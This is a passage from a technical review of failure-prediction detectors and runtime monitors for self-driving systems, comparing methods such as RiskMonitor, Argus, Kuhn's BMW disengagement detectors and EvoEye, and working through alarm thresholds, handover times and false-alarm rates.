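Some disengagements also had nothing to do with difficult driving. Fridman and colleagues treat every disengagement as a case that a human handled better. However, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of Tesla users, found that some drivers take over because they enjoy driving. No detector could predict such a takeover from the road, so these cases may make the method look worse than it is. Fridman and colleagues' abstract says annotators had labelled the predicted disengagements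 as challenging, but their description of the test includes all disengagements.

The researchers also installed the system in a Tesla Model S, where it displayed a warning within 200 milliseconds. In an evening rush-hour demonstration, it seemed to warn of several difficult situations, but one drive is not enough to tell how often it would be wrong.

In an image-classification test in the same paper, two networks disagreed on 23.3% of the images. Those disagreements included 57.6% of the main network's errors. On the other 42.4% of its errors, both networks gave the same wrong answer. The networks had different designs but the same training images. Autopilot and the second steering network differed in both design and training, which should reduce shared mistakes, but a weaker second network will also disagree when Autopilot is right.

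### Do internal signals add anything?

Modern planners provide much more internal information than a steering angle and its variance. VAD, for example, summarises the scene and the car's situation in 512 numbers before it outputs a path. A small network can be trained on labelled examples as a detector that learns which patterns in these numbers precede errors. In a September 2026 audit, Advani tested whether such a detector does better than one that uses only information from outside the planner.

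The outside information consisted of 24 numbers: nine for the car's own motion, three for the navigation command and twelve for the six points of the planned path. The audit trained one small network on these, another on the internal features and a third on both. The tests used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. The table gives the AUROC for several definitions of failure, all covering the next three seconds.

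| Failure on a recorded frame | Internal features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Path over 2 m from the human's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| The same, or a collision the human avoided | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Path over 1 m to the side of the human's after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction over 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
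| Path touches a road edge the human avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The internal features predicted most failures well, but the outside information usually did better. Adding the internal features to the outside information gave no statistically clear improvement. Under the second definition, discarding the highest-scoring fifth of frames would reduce the failure rate from 31.4% to 20.0% with internal features, 17.1% with outside information and 17.6% with both.

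VAD calculates its path from the internal features, so the path probably already contains much of their useful information. Adding 512 inputs to the existing 24 also makes a small network more likely to learn accidental patterns, which may be why the combined score was often slightly lower.

The conclusion depended on the choice of baseline. Under the second definition, a baseline using only the car's motion and the command scored 0.753, and one using the path and the command scored 0.815. The internal features scored 0.844, so a study that tried only one of these baselines would have concluded that access to the planner was valuable.

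The audit found the same pattern in LaneSegNet, the network that maps lanes. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the matching real ones. A detector using internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780, and one using 167 numbers that describe the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length and curvature, reached 0.825. Using both kinds of information gave 0.811, a change of −0.014 from the second detector (95% confidence interval −0.035 to +0.008). Repeating the training from five random starts gave an average change of +0.006, and combining the scores of two finished detectors gave +0.007. Both confidence intervals included zero. The test measures error only on matched lanes, so it ignores lanes that LaneSegNet missed completely.

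These results are weaker evidence against internal signals than they might seem. The first four definitions compare VAD's path with the human's, and the outside detector receives VAD's path as input, so it already has one of the two paths being compared. It can also exploit simple regularities. A fast car covers more ground in three seconds, so any error in its planned speed produces a larger distance between the paths. For differences in direction, the navigation command alone reached 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns, no detector did much better than chance.

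The last two definitions are a fairer test because they depend on other road users and road edges, which the outside information does not include. Every detector did worse on them, and internal features still offered no clear advantage. Advani tried only small networks on two driving models, so a more elaborate detector might get more from the internal features. Earlier research also found that a car's own motion is unusually informative in nuScenes, where a network given little else can compete with camera-based planners. The outside baseline might therefore be weaker on other recordings.

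### Errors on logged drives and failures on the road

The VAD results come from an open-loop test, in which no car follows the planned paths and every frame comes from a recorded human drive. As in the offline tests of steering networks, small errors therefore cannot add up the way they can in closed-loop driving, where the car follows the model's plans. A safe plan can also count as a failure, for example if VAD plans to wait behind a parked van that the human drove around.

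Open-loop tests also differ from closed-loop driving because recorded road users react to the human's car rather than to the planned path. The path may therefore cross that of a cyclist who would have braked. A closed-loop planner also replans several times a second, so it can correct a bad plan before it causes harm. A detector with a high open-loop AUROC may therefore flag harmless plans, and it has not been exposed to the situations that a planner's own mistakes create.

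### RiskMonitor and Argus after the audit

According to the audit, RiskMonitor is the closest precedent for its VAD experiments. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. During training, planners such as VAD receive a penalty when their path overlaps another road user. RiskMonitor leaves the trained planner unchanged and trains a small network to predict, from the planner's internal features, whether that penalty would be above zero.

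One version uses only the internal features, and a second also uses the position of each road user's predicted path relative to the car's own. On nuScenes recordings with four planners, the second version had a significantly higher AUROC than the first and than every baseline, including deep ensembles. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, between 46.5% and 63.1% of its alarms were correct.

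RiskMonitor predicts well from the planner's internal features, but the audit shows that such success does not establish that a detector needs access to them. Xiong and colleagues did not compare RiskMonitor with a detector trained on the same labels using only the car's motion, the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. They did compare it with fixed rules and a statistical model that used the predicted paths, and found both unreliable, but neither is as strong as a trained network. Their results also suggest that the planner's outputs contain information that a detector does not easily extract from the internal features.

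RiskMonitor points to a gap in the audit, which left the predicted paths of other road users out of the outside information for VAD. This may be why that information predicted close passes poorly, with an AUROC of 0.703. Adding the paths might give the outside detector a clear lead.

RiskMonitor also has closed-loop results, which the audit lacks. In NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded drives, the car braked to a standstill when the predicted risk was high. The UniAD planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 26.5% with internal features alone and to 23.7% with the predicted paths added. The alarms came early enough to be useful, and most of the benefit did not require the predicted paths. But the scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, and about half of the samples preceded a collision. The collision rate doesn't measure how often the car would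 stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checks each planned path against the predicted movements of other road users over the next three seconds, without using the planner's internal features. It predicts these movements with a simple model of vehicle motion and enlarges the vehicles' outlines over time to allow for errors. It records a hazard if the outlines overlap and the time to the predicted collision is not increasing. It also checks for ignored stop signals and for a car that has stopped without reason. When enough recent frames contain a hazard, a cautious rule-based driver takes over until the planner's new paths have been safe for a set number of frames.

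In CARLA, VAD completed 17% of 220 short routes without a violation on its own and 39% with Argus, and its collisions fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per kilometre. UniAD's success rate rose from 14% to 40% with Argus, and to 52% when Argus received the true positions of everything around the car instead of estimates from the cameras, so better perception is an obvious way to improve this detector. No planner completed any of the 20 longer routes without a violation, with or without Argus.

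Wang and colleagues report an F3 score of 0.899 for takeover decisions. F3 weights recall more heavily than precision, so a detector with perfect recall could reach that score with a precision of only 47%. They count a takeover as necessary if a violation follows within three seconds. But a successful takeover prevents the violation, so the score is hard to interpret for a system that is in control. The drop in collisions is better evidence, although it measures the combined effect of the alarms and the replacement driver.

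The audit's criticism of internal features does not apply to Argus, which uses planned paths and perception data. The audit's results make this approach more attractive. Such a detector can work with different planners, and engineers don't have to retrain it whenever an update changes a planner's internal features. Wang and colleagues also connected Argus to Apollo, whose chain of modules has no single set of internal features.

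## Training a detector on recorded failures

RiskMonitor and the small networks in Advani's audit learned from labelled errors in planned paths. Developers can use the same supervised method on failures of the whole car. They collect sequences of driving that ended in a failure and sequences that did not, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

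loss = −*y* log *s* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)

The label *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 for safe driving. A failure scoring 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one scoring 0.1 adds 2.3, so training concentrates on correcting confident mistakes.

Such a detector responds to signs that came before past failures, whether or not those signs are unusual. It could therefore ignore a strange but harmless object and still raise an alarm at a familiar junction where the car often fails. Kuhn calls this approach introspection and argues that it suits overconfident driving systems, because the detector learns from recorded failures no matter how certain the system was at the time.

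### Learning from disagreements with a human driver

An early version of the method needed neither crashes nor disengagements. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a driving network on recordings from Swiss roads to predict the human driver's speed and steering wheel angle. They then ran it on other recordings and marked a failure wherever its prediction differed too much from what the human did:

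failure at time *t* if |angle difference| ≥ *T*ₐ or |speed difference| ≥ *T*ₛ

The detector learned to predict whether such a failure would occur within the next two seconds. It had almost the same structure as the driving network. An image network called ResNet34 processed the last four video frames, LSTMs combined the result with recent speeds and steering angles, and a final layer output "safe" or "hazardous".

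Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 sequences into three equal parts. They used one to train the driving network, one to train the detector and one to test both. A network makes fewer mistakes on its own training images than on new ones, so a detector trained on the driving network's images would have seen too few failures.

In the test, a human took over at the moments the detector ranked as most hazardous. For comparison, the human took over at regular intervals for the same share of the time. The table shows how much the detector improved safety over regular handovers, under three definitions of failure.

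| Share of time driven by the human | 5° or 2 km/h | 7° or 3 km/h | 10° or 5 km/h |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

The gain is probably a ratio between the numbers of failures that remain. If so, handing control to the human at regular intervals for a quarter of the time leaves 75% of the failures, while handing over when the detector chooses leaves about 30% under the loosest definition and 63% under the strictest. Hecker and colleagues suggest that the strict labels are too sensitive to small, random movements in the human's driving. Five degrees at the steering wheel is a slight correction, and two good drivers could easily differ by that much.

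The detector also did better than Monte Carlo dropout, which used no failure labels. But many of the labels did not mark dangerous driving. The driving network's predictions differed from the human's driving most often at intersections, partly because the network had no route information. If the human turned right and the network predicted going straight on, the moment counted as a failure even if both choices were safe. The detector therefore learned in part to recognise places where drivers have a choice. The network also never controlled the car, so nobody knows which of these differences would have led to misbehaviour.

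Later work also trained detectors to predict another network's errors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents a detector that estimates the size of the steering error from maps of the pixels that influenced the steering. *CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts an end-to-end planner's training penalty, as RiskMonitor does.

### Three detectors for BMW's test cars

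Kuhn used disengagements from BMW's test drives as labels, so the failures came from a system driving a real car. The samples cut from each ten-second sequence last three seconds and start a tenth of a second apart, so they overlap. Separate networks learned from the car's motion, the camera images and the planned paths.

The motion detector receives the five measurements of the car's state, such as its speed and steering angle. Two 40-unit LSTM layers process the 30 frames of a sample in both directions, and three ordinary layers turn the result into a probability of failure. Removing any one of the five measurements and retraining lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

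The camera detector works with changes between images. Kuhn converted the frames to greyscale, took four of them one second apart and subtracted each from the next. The three differences became the colour channels of a single picture:

*D*(*t*) = [*I*(*t*) − *I*(*t* − 1 s), *I*(*t* − 1 s) − *I*(*t* − 2 s), *I*(*t* − 2 s) − *I*(*t* − 3 s)]

Empty sky almost disappears from such a picture, while a car that cuts in stands out. Because the picture has the same format as an ordinary photograph, Kuhn could reuse ResNet50, a network already trained to classify photographs, and retrain only its last ten layers. This reduced the risk that the network would memorise a few thousand failures.

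The path detector looks for changes of plan. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2021) proposed it because a car that cannot work out how to get past an obstacle may plan a different manoeuvre every second while still driving straight ahead. In one BMW recording, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left without making it, until the human took over. The detector rotates each sample's 30 paths so that the latest one always points the same way, and feeds them to an LSTM. The paths' average curvature was also higher before disengagements, above 45° in the last four seconds compared with about 25° in undisturbed driving. But a simple classifier that used only each path's curvature and length reached an AUROC of 0.72, while the LSTM reached 0.87 with the full paths.

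Each detector produces ten scores a second. To keep a bump in the road from setting off an alarm, Kuhn averaged the last 30 scores:

smoothed score(*t*) = (1/30) Σ score(*t* − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 29

Averaging over three seconds raised the motion detector's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2% in a first experiment. However, it also delays detection, because a sudden danger has to raise the average before the detector reacts.

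For the combined detector, Kuhn averaged the three probabilities and smoothed the result. If the motion detector gives 0.3, the camera detector 0.8 and the path detector 0.7, the combined score before smoothing is 0.6. Learning separate weights for the three did not noticeably improve the accuracy. The table shows the results on a slightly larger data set with 2,624 disengagements. Some of the original recordings lacked planned paths, so Kuhn added another month of test drives.

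| Input | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motion | 78.8% | 0.852 | 3.8 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 | 5.9 ms |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Images and paths | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Most of the improvement came from adding a second kind of input to the camera images. Adding data on the car's motion as well raised the accuracy by only another 0.3 points, which is well within the variation expected from a test set of about 500 sequences.

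Kuhn also tried methods that do not learn from failures. On the original BMW data, an ensemble of five steering networks had an AUROC of 0.64, although ensembles had caught almost every failure in Grewal and colleagues' simulator tests. *Arguing Machines* had reported 90% accuracy on Tesla's Autopilot for its method of comparing two driving systems, but on the BMW data the method had an accuracy of 57% and an AUROC of 0.58. Part of this decline may come from Kuhn's version, in which the second network learned to steer from BMW's automated driving and so would tend to agree with it. Even so, the differences are large enough to suggest that training on recorded failures helped a great deal.

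### Warnings seven seconds ahead

The combined detector flagged more than 86% of the failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false positive rate below 15%. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) reported in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* that an earlier version without planned paths flagged 85%, with a false positive rate of 20%.

The detector did almost as well seven seconds ahead as it did over the whole sequence. It probably recognises difficult places, because if it relied on events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, its performance should rise steeply just before the disengagement. Kuhn and colleagues likewise say that the camera detector recognises generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections, while the motion detector responds to sudden braking or swerving. A warning about a difficult place can still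 be useful, but a driver who crosses ten busy junctions on the way to work might get a warning at each one.

The motion detector appears to have learned a simpler shortcut, treating slow driving as a sign of failure. On average, the cars drove faster in the undisturbed sequences than before disengagements. The undisturbed sequences that the detector classified correctly had almost twice the average speed of those it wrongly flagged, and the cars drove over 50% faster in the failures it missed than in those it caught. The combined detector's mistakes showed no clear pattern in speed or steering, so its other inputs may have reduced the reliance on speed. A stricter test would match each failure with undisturbed driving on the same kind of road and at a similar speed.

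The motion detector also improved noticeably in the last three seconds, when the safety driver may already have been starting to brake or steer. For this reason, *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when people take over from driver-assistance systems, separates recognising a takeover in progress from anticipating one. The result seven seconds ahead is less likely to reflect the driver's own actions, because few drivers start to take over that early.

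Smoothing makes the early result harder to apply to continuous driving. Seven seconds before the disengagement, the detector has processed only the first three seconds of the recording and produced one score, so there are no earlier scores to average it with. In continuous driving, the average would also include scores from the preceding three seconds. If those were low, the alarm would come later than in the test.

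### Could the test data overlap with the training data?

Kuhn almost certainly divided the sequences into training, validation and test sets before cutting them into samples, because the thesis counts the test data in whole sequences, 255 with a failure and 255 without, and plots the accuracy over the full length of each. However, it also describes the data set as a collection of samples with an 80/10/10 split, which leaves open the possibility that Kuhn distributed the samples at random. Neighbouring samples from one sequence share 29 of their 30 frames, so a random split would have given almost every test sample a near copy in the training data, and a network could have scored well by remembering it.

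Different sequences can still come from the same drive, and Kuhn does not mention keeping drives, days or locations together when splitting the data. BMW's cars disengaged so often around Munich that they probably failed repeatedly at some junctions and roadworks. If one of those failures was in the training data and another in the test data, the camera detector could recognise the place. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which analyses 308 disengagements of driver-assistance systems, uses different drivers for training and testing. The equivalent for BMW's cars would be a test on roads absent from the training data. Without one, the 89.1% measures how well the detector works on roads that are largely in its training data, and its accuracy in another city could be lower.

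The choice of three-second samples may also have slightly inflated the results. Kuhn compared five lengths on the test sequences and kept the best. The smoothed accuracies for one to five seconds were 69.5%, 70.1%, 78.2%, 73.3% and 74.2%. The isolated peak at three seconds suggests that luck contributed.

### How EvoEye scores collision risk

EvoEye, which Cheng and colleagues presented in July 2026, monitors Baidu Apollo in the CARLA simulator. It learns from simulated collisions and uses information from inside Apollo. Cheng and colleagues kept Apollo's perception running, so their data include perception errors. Many earlier tests of Apollo skipped perception and gave the system the true positions of other vehicles.

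The detector computes its score in four steps:

1. In each frame, it reads the positions, directions and speeds of other road users from perception, their expected paths from prediction, the car's own path from planning and the driving commands from control.
2. A small network for each module turns its messages into a fixed list of numbers. The number of road users changes from frame to frame, so the networks for perception and prediction process each road user separately and then take a weighted average. Training determines how much weight to give to each one.
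3. Another network merges the four lists into a description of the frame.
4. A further network combines the descriptions of the last ten frames and outputs the probability of a collision within three seconds.

The detector has about 35,000 weights, compared with more than 25 million in Kuhn's camera detector. It can be this small because it relies on Apollo to find the vehicles in the sensor data. This also means it has no direct way to detect an obstacle that Apollo's perception misses.

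Cheng and colleagues tested the detector in two kinds of traffic. On the highway, six other vehicles overtake, cut in or brake suddenly. At an intersection without protected turns, five vehicles cross the car's path, turn in front of it or merge. The researchers sampled separate runs for training and testing.

| Data | Runs | Runs with a collision | Frames | Unsafe frames |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
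| Highway, training | 107 | 33 | 63,191 | 1,947 (3.1%) |
| Highway, test | 100 | 25 | 55,147 | 1,475 (2.7%) |
| Intersection, training | 177 | 110 | 54,094 | 6,490 (12.0%) |
| Intersection, test | 177 | 92 | 62,382 | 5,428 (8.7%) |

The frame counts make the data set look larger than it is. The 1,947 unsafe highway frames come from only 33 collisions, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

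### EvoEye against simpler warning rules

The comparison included two rules that need no training. Time-to-collision (TTC) divides the gap to another vehicle by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second is two seconds from a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) uses physical models to calculate how much distance a car should keep ahead and to the side, and raises an alarm when the car has less. Both rules used Apollo's estimates of vehicle positions and speeds. SelfOracle, adapted to the simulated camera images, was the only other learned detector.

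The table shows the results with thresholds set to flag about 5% of safe frames. The figures for the two learned detectors are averages over three training runs.

| Traffic | Detector | Precision | Recall | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway | TTC | 12.9% | 23.1% | 0.711 | 0.084 |
| Highway | RSS | 15.9% | 31.8% | 0.688 | 0.112 |
| Highway | SelfOracle | 16.0% | 30.6% | 0.782 | 0.125 |
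| Highway | EvoEye | 20.4% | 47.0% | 0.872 | 0.208 |
| Intersection | TTC | 32.5% | 21.6% | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Intersection | RSS | 37.0% | 26.9% | 0.668 | 0.230 |
| Intersection | SelfOracle | 49.6% | 52.5% | 0.903 | 0.491 |
| Intersection | EvoEye | 56.3% | 76.3% | 0.965 | 0.749 |

EvoEye's detector did best in both settings and also warned earlier. Its average lead time, counting only alarms that lasted at least three frames, was 2.3 seconds on the highway and 2.5 at the intersection, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 seconds for SelfOracle. Those averages cover only the collisions each detector caught, and the way Cheng and colleagues labelled the frames limited lead times to three seconds.

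On the highway, though, precision and recall were both poor. Precision was low mostly because unsafe frames were rare. If they had been as common as at the intersection, the same detector would have had a precision of about 47%. Recall was low partly because a scene that will end in a collision can look the same as one that won't until another car starts to cut in. The detector also had only 33 collisions to learn from, and its recall varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of safe frames, recall fell to 17.6%.

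The high AUROC at the intersection may partly reflect the design of the test. A version of the detector that used only Apollo's steering, throttle and braking commands reached 0.932 there, although those commands contain no direct information about other vehicles. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the commands reveal an inadequate response to danger. Alternatively, the car may approach, enter and leave the junction in a similar way in every run, with most collisions happening at one stage. A detector could then identify many safe frames just by recognising the stage. This would also help to explain why SelfOracle, which does not assess whether vehicles are on a collision course, reached an AUROC of 0.903.

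Reading all four modules helped only slightly. A version that used only the predicted paths of other road users scored an F1 of 26.9% on the highway and 63.4% at the intersection, compared with 28.4% and 64.8% for the full detector. At the stricter threshold, the paths-only version did better than the full detector in both settings. Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so an engineer could probably start with predicted paths alone and lose little.

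### Searching for the detector's mistakes

Simulation allows developers to produce new examples of whatever a detector gets wrong. EvoEye does this with a loop:

1. It trains the detector on the initial runs and calculates the detector's average error on each run. The error is the mean difference between the score *s* and the label *y*, ignoring the sign: error = (1/*n*) Σ |*s* − *y*|.
2. It picks an earlier run at random and looks at similar runs, whose speeds, positions and other settings lie within 20% of each setting's range.
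3. It calculates how promising that neighbourhood is. The value *V* rises with the mean error *μ* and its standard deviation *σ*, and falls with the density *D* of runs already tried there: *V* = ½(*μ* + 2*σ*)(1 − *D*).
4. With probability 0.15 + 0.7*V*, it creates a new run in the same neighbourhood. Otherwise it draws new settings from the whole range.
5. It simulates the new run and adds it to the data. After every ten new runs, it retrains the detector on everything collected so far and recalculates all the errors.

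A high standard deviation means the detector handles some similar runs well and others badly, so the search may be close to the edge of a blind spot. Lowering *V* in densely explored neighbourhoods keeps the search from repeatedly producing variations of one mistake.

The error used in the first step gives little weight to missed collisions because few frames in a run are unsafe. An average highway run has about 590 frames, of which about 59 are unsafe if it ends in a collision. If the detector misses that collision completely but classifies every other frame correctly, the error is only about 0.1. A safe run with false alarms in a fifth of its frames would have a higher error. The search may therefore favour long false alarms over missed collisions, which matter more for safety. Giving safe and unsafe frames the same total weight would correct this.

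Cheng and colleagues added 50 runs over five rounds. For comparison, they also tried adding 50 random runs or 50 runs chosen by AV-Fuzzer, which searches for collisions regardless of what the detector predicts. The table shows F1 scores with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 5%. The "hard" runs are collisions from the test set that the initial detector missed at the stricter threshold.

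| Test data | Initial detector | Random runs | AV-Fuzzer | EvoEye's search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway, all | 28.4% | 31.3% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Highway, hard | 36.5% | 40.7% | 42.4% | 52.1% |
| Intersection, all | 64.8% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Intersection, hard | 49.9% | 55.6% | 59.0% | 62.0% |

On the full highway test, retraining raised precision from 20.4% to 23.5% and recall from 47.0% to 53.9%. Random runs produced about two thirds of the improvement in F1, so much of it came from having more data. The 4.3-point gain in F1 is also no larger than the initial detector's standard deviation across training runs. At the intersection, where the detector already had 110 collisions to learn from, retraining made almost no difference.

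The search's benefit is clearer on the hard runs, especially on the highway, where recall rose from 25.3% to 39.8%. Any method would probably have improved on the initial detector here, because Cheng and colleagues selected these runs for that detector's bad results, which may have been partly bad luck. But the alternatives had the same advantage, and EvoEye's search still beat the better of them by 9.7 points. The F1 scores are higher on the hard runs than on the full highway test only because the hard runs all end in collisions and contain relatively few safe frames.

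Cheng and colleagues have not tested EvoEye on a real vehicle. They note that Apollo's internal messages could differ between simulation and the road, even though the detector does not process images itself.

### What real and simulated failures teach

Kuhn's figures look much better than EvoEye's on the highway partly because half of Kuhn's test sequences ended in a disengagement. If failures were as rare as in EvoEye's highway test, Kuhn's recall of 86% and false positive rate of 15% would give a precision of about 14%. The two detectors also predict different events, disengagements for Kuhn's and collisions for EvoEye.

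Real disengagements include problems that nobody thought to simulate. In BMW's recordings, safety drivers took over in snow, at construction sites and after abandoned lane changes, all among real road users. A detector trained on these examples can learn that a certain kind of junction is difficult for this car, even if nobody described the junction in advance. But a takeover does not show whether the car would have crashed, and developers cannot produce more real examples of a rare failure on demand.

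In simulation, the collision happens and its time is known exactly. Researchers can change one vehicle's speed and rerun the scene to find out which difference led to the crash. A detector needs such pairs of near misses and collisions to learn the boundary between them, and no fleet could safely collect them on public roads. However, all of EvoEye's examples come from one highway scenario and one intersection scenario, and the only failures are collisions, so a car that stops for no reason or drives around a school bus would count as safe.

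### Failures missing from the training data

A classifier learns to separate the failures in its training data from the safe driving, but training does not determine how it scores a new kind of failure. In its press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, the Technical University of Munich acknowledges that Kuhn's system can recognise potentially critical situations only if similar ones have occurred before.

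Waymo's school-bus failures, which began with a software update, are an example. A detector like Kuhn's motion detector might have flagged a car creeping past a bus at 5 mph, but only because it associates low speed with trouble, so it would also flag cars in a queue. EvoEye's loop would not have found the problem unless someone had added school buses to the simulator and labelled illegal passing as a failure. The loop finds combinations of existing settings that the detector gets wrong, but it cannot add new kinds of road user or new traffic rules.

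Neither study tests how often its detector misses failures unlike those in its training data. Cheng and colleagues could train their detector on highway collisions and test it at the intersection. Kuhn could leave every disengagement at a construction site out of the training data and measure how many of them the detector still catches. Tests that include every kind of failure in both the training and test data cannot measure this.

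In another thesis experiment, Kuhn trained a network to predict which pixels of a street image a perception network would label wrongly, for example by mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle. The trained network did better than Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble on 21 of 31 object classes. But the uncertainty-based methods, which need no recorded failures, did better on rare classes with few training examples. Combining the trained network with uncertainty-based methods gave better results than either approach alone.

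Kuhn therefore suggests adding a detector of unusual inputs to the one that predicts disengagements. Together they could respond to known failures and unfamiliar scenes, but each would add false alarms. If each flags 5% of safe driving, the two together flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. Both could still miss a new mistake in a familiar scene.

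## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring performance

Any alarm threshold is a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. SelfOracle's gamma distribution helps developers meet a target false alarm rate, but it doesn't determine what that target should be. The right target depends on the consequences of missed failures and false alarms, and on how the car responds to an alarm.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

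Suppose that a share π of all windows precede a failure. A failure costs *L*, an unnecessary response costs *A*, and the response prevents a share *e* of the failures that the detector flags. The expected cost per window is then

cost = π · *L* · (1 − *e* · recall) + (1 − π) · *A* · false positive rate

Developers can measure recall and the false positive rate at many thresholds on recordings set aside for this purpose, then choose the threshold with the lowest cost. The formula leaves out the cost of responding to a correct alarm, which is small compared with that of a crash.

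A detector is better than no detector only if

false alarms per correct alarm < *e* · *L* / *A*

The table applies this limit to four responses. The costs and percentages are invented, with a crash costing 10,000 times as much as a false warning.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Crashes prevented | Most false alarms per correct one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warning the driver | 1 | 20% | 2,000 |
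| Slowing down | 5 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Handing over to the driver | 20 | 40% | 200 |
| Stopping at the roadside | 100 | 80% | 80 |

A car can therefore slow down at a fairly low score and stop only at a much higher one. The number of alarms also matters, because a driver who gets many false warnings will start to ignore warnings, and each correct one will then prevent fewer crashes.

How a system responds to a fault can matter more than how well it detects one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests a monitor on a simulated car that receives faulty route commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or crossing a restricted area. The monitor predicts the effect of each command a few steps ahead and replaces bad ones with a fallback that keeps the car in a lane and slows it down. Over 108 runs, the success rate rose from 44% to 73%.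 The fallback had switched on in all 30 runs that the paper lists as unsuccessful. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of these failures and late or missing detection to only 9, so most of them would probably have happened even with better detection.

More frequent intervention did not help either. A collision-avoidance method in the same test intervened about 50 times per run, and the car succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 44% without a monitor. Tsai and Hariri's own monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

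False alarms do less harm when the car can quickly undo the response. Wang and colleagues designed Argus to return control to the planner once its paths are safe again, so a false alarm leads only to a short period of cautious driving. A false alarm that stops the car on a motorway could cause a crash.

### Handover times and lead times

A handover prevents a failure only if the driver can take over in time. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on handovers. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

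An analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers gave shorter times, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how fast a passenger absorbed in a film would react. Takeover time also depends on conditions such as traffic. In one experiment, young drivers took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

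Some drivers take far longer than average to respond, so a system designed around the average would give them too little time. The first touch of the brake is also only the start of a takeover, because the driver still has to understand the scene and complete a manoeuvre. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the recommended time for a takeover request is therefore 5 to 15 seconds before the hazard. In ten of these experiments, drivers needed 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the recommended times left another 6 seconds. However, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm because they cannot yet see the danger.

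Detectors that predict simulated crashes give much less warning. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector on the internal features of three end-to-end planners driving in CARLA. It predicts collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route within the next two seconds. The table compares its lead time with that of earlier detectors. The SRP figures are calculated from the published averages and, like EvoEye's, cover only the failures the detector caught.

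| Detector | What it predicts | Lead time |
|---|---|---:|
| SRP | Simulated collisions and violations | about 1.4–1.7 s on average |
| EvoEye | Simulated collisions | 2.3–2.5 s on average |
| SelfOracle | Simulated crashes in worsening weather | up to 6 s |
| Kuhn's combined detector | Disengagements on real roads | up to 7 s |

The average warnings from SRP and EvoEye are shorter than the average takeover time, so they suit automatic braking better than a handover. Even 2.3 seconds is useful for braking. A car braking hard from 108 km/h, at 7 m/s², slows to about 50 km/h in that time and loses almost four fifths of its kinetic energy. Kuhn's seven-second warning falls within the recommended range for a handover, but the driver would also have to trust the alarm.

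### From a balanced test to 100 hours of driving

Kuhn's combined detector flagged just over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate just under 15%. The test set contained equal numbers of failures and undisturbed sequences, so most alarms were correct:

precision = 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.15) = 85%

Suppose instead that the car fails once every 100 hours. A hundred hours contain 36,000 ten-second windows, and only one of them precedes the failure. With the same recall and false positive rate, the expected numbers of alarms are

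correct alarms = 0.86 × 1 = 0.86

false alarms = 0.15 × 35,999 ≈ 5,400

That is about 5,400 false alarms for each failure, or about 6,300 for each failure the detector catches. The driver would get a false alarm every 67 seconds on average, which is far too often to justify any of the four responses in the cost table. The number of separate alarms might be lower, because false alarms tend to cluster, for example while the car waits at a busy junction. The false positive rate could also be lower on an empty motorway than in Kuhn's test.

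To have only one false alarm per 100 hours, the detector would need

false positive rate = 1 / 35,999 ≈ 0.0028%

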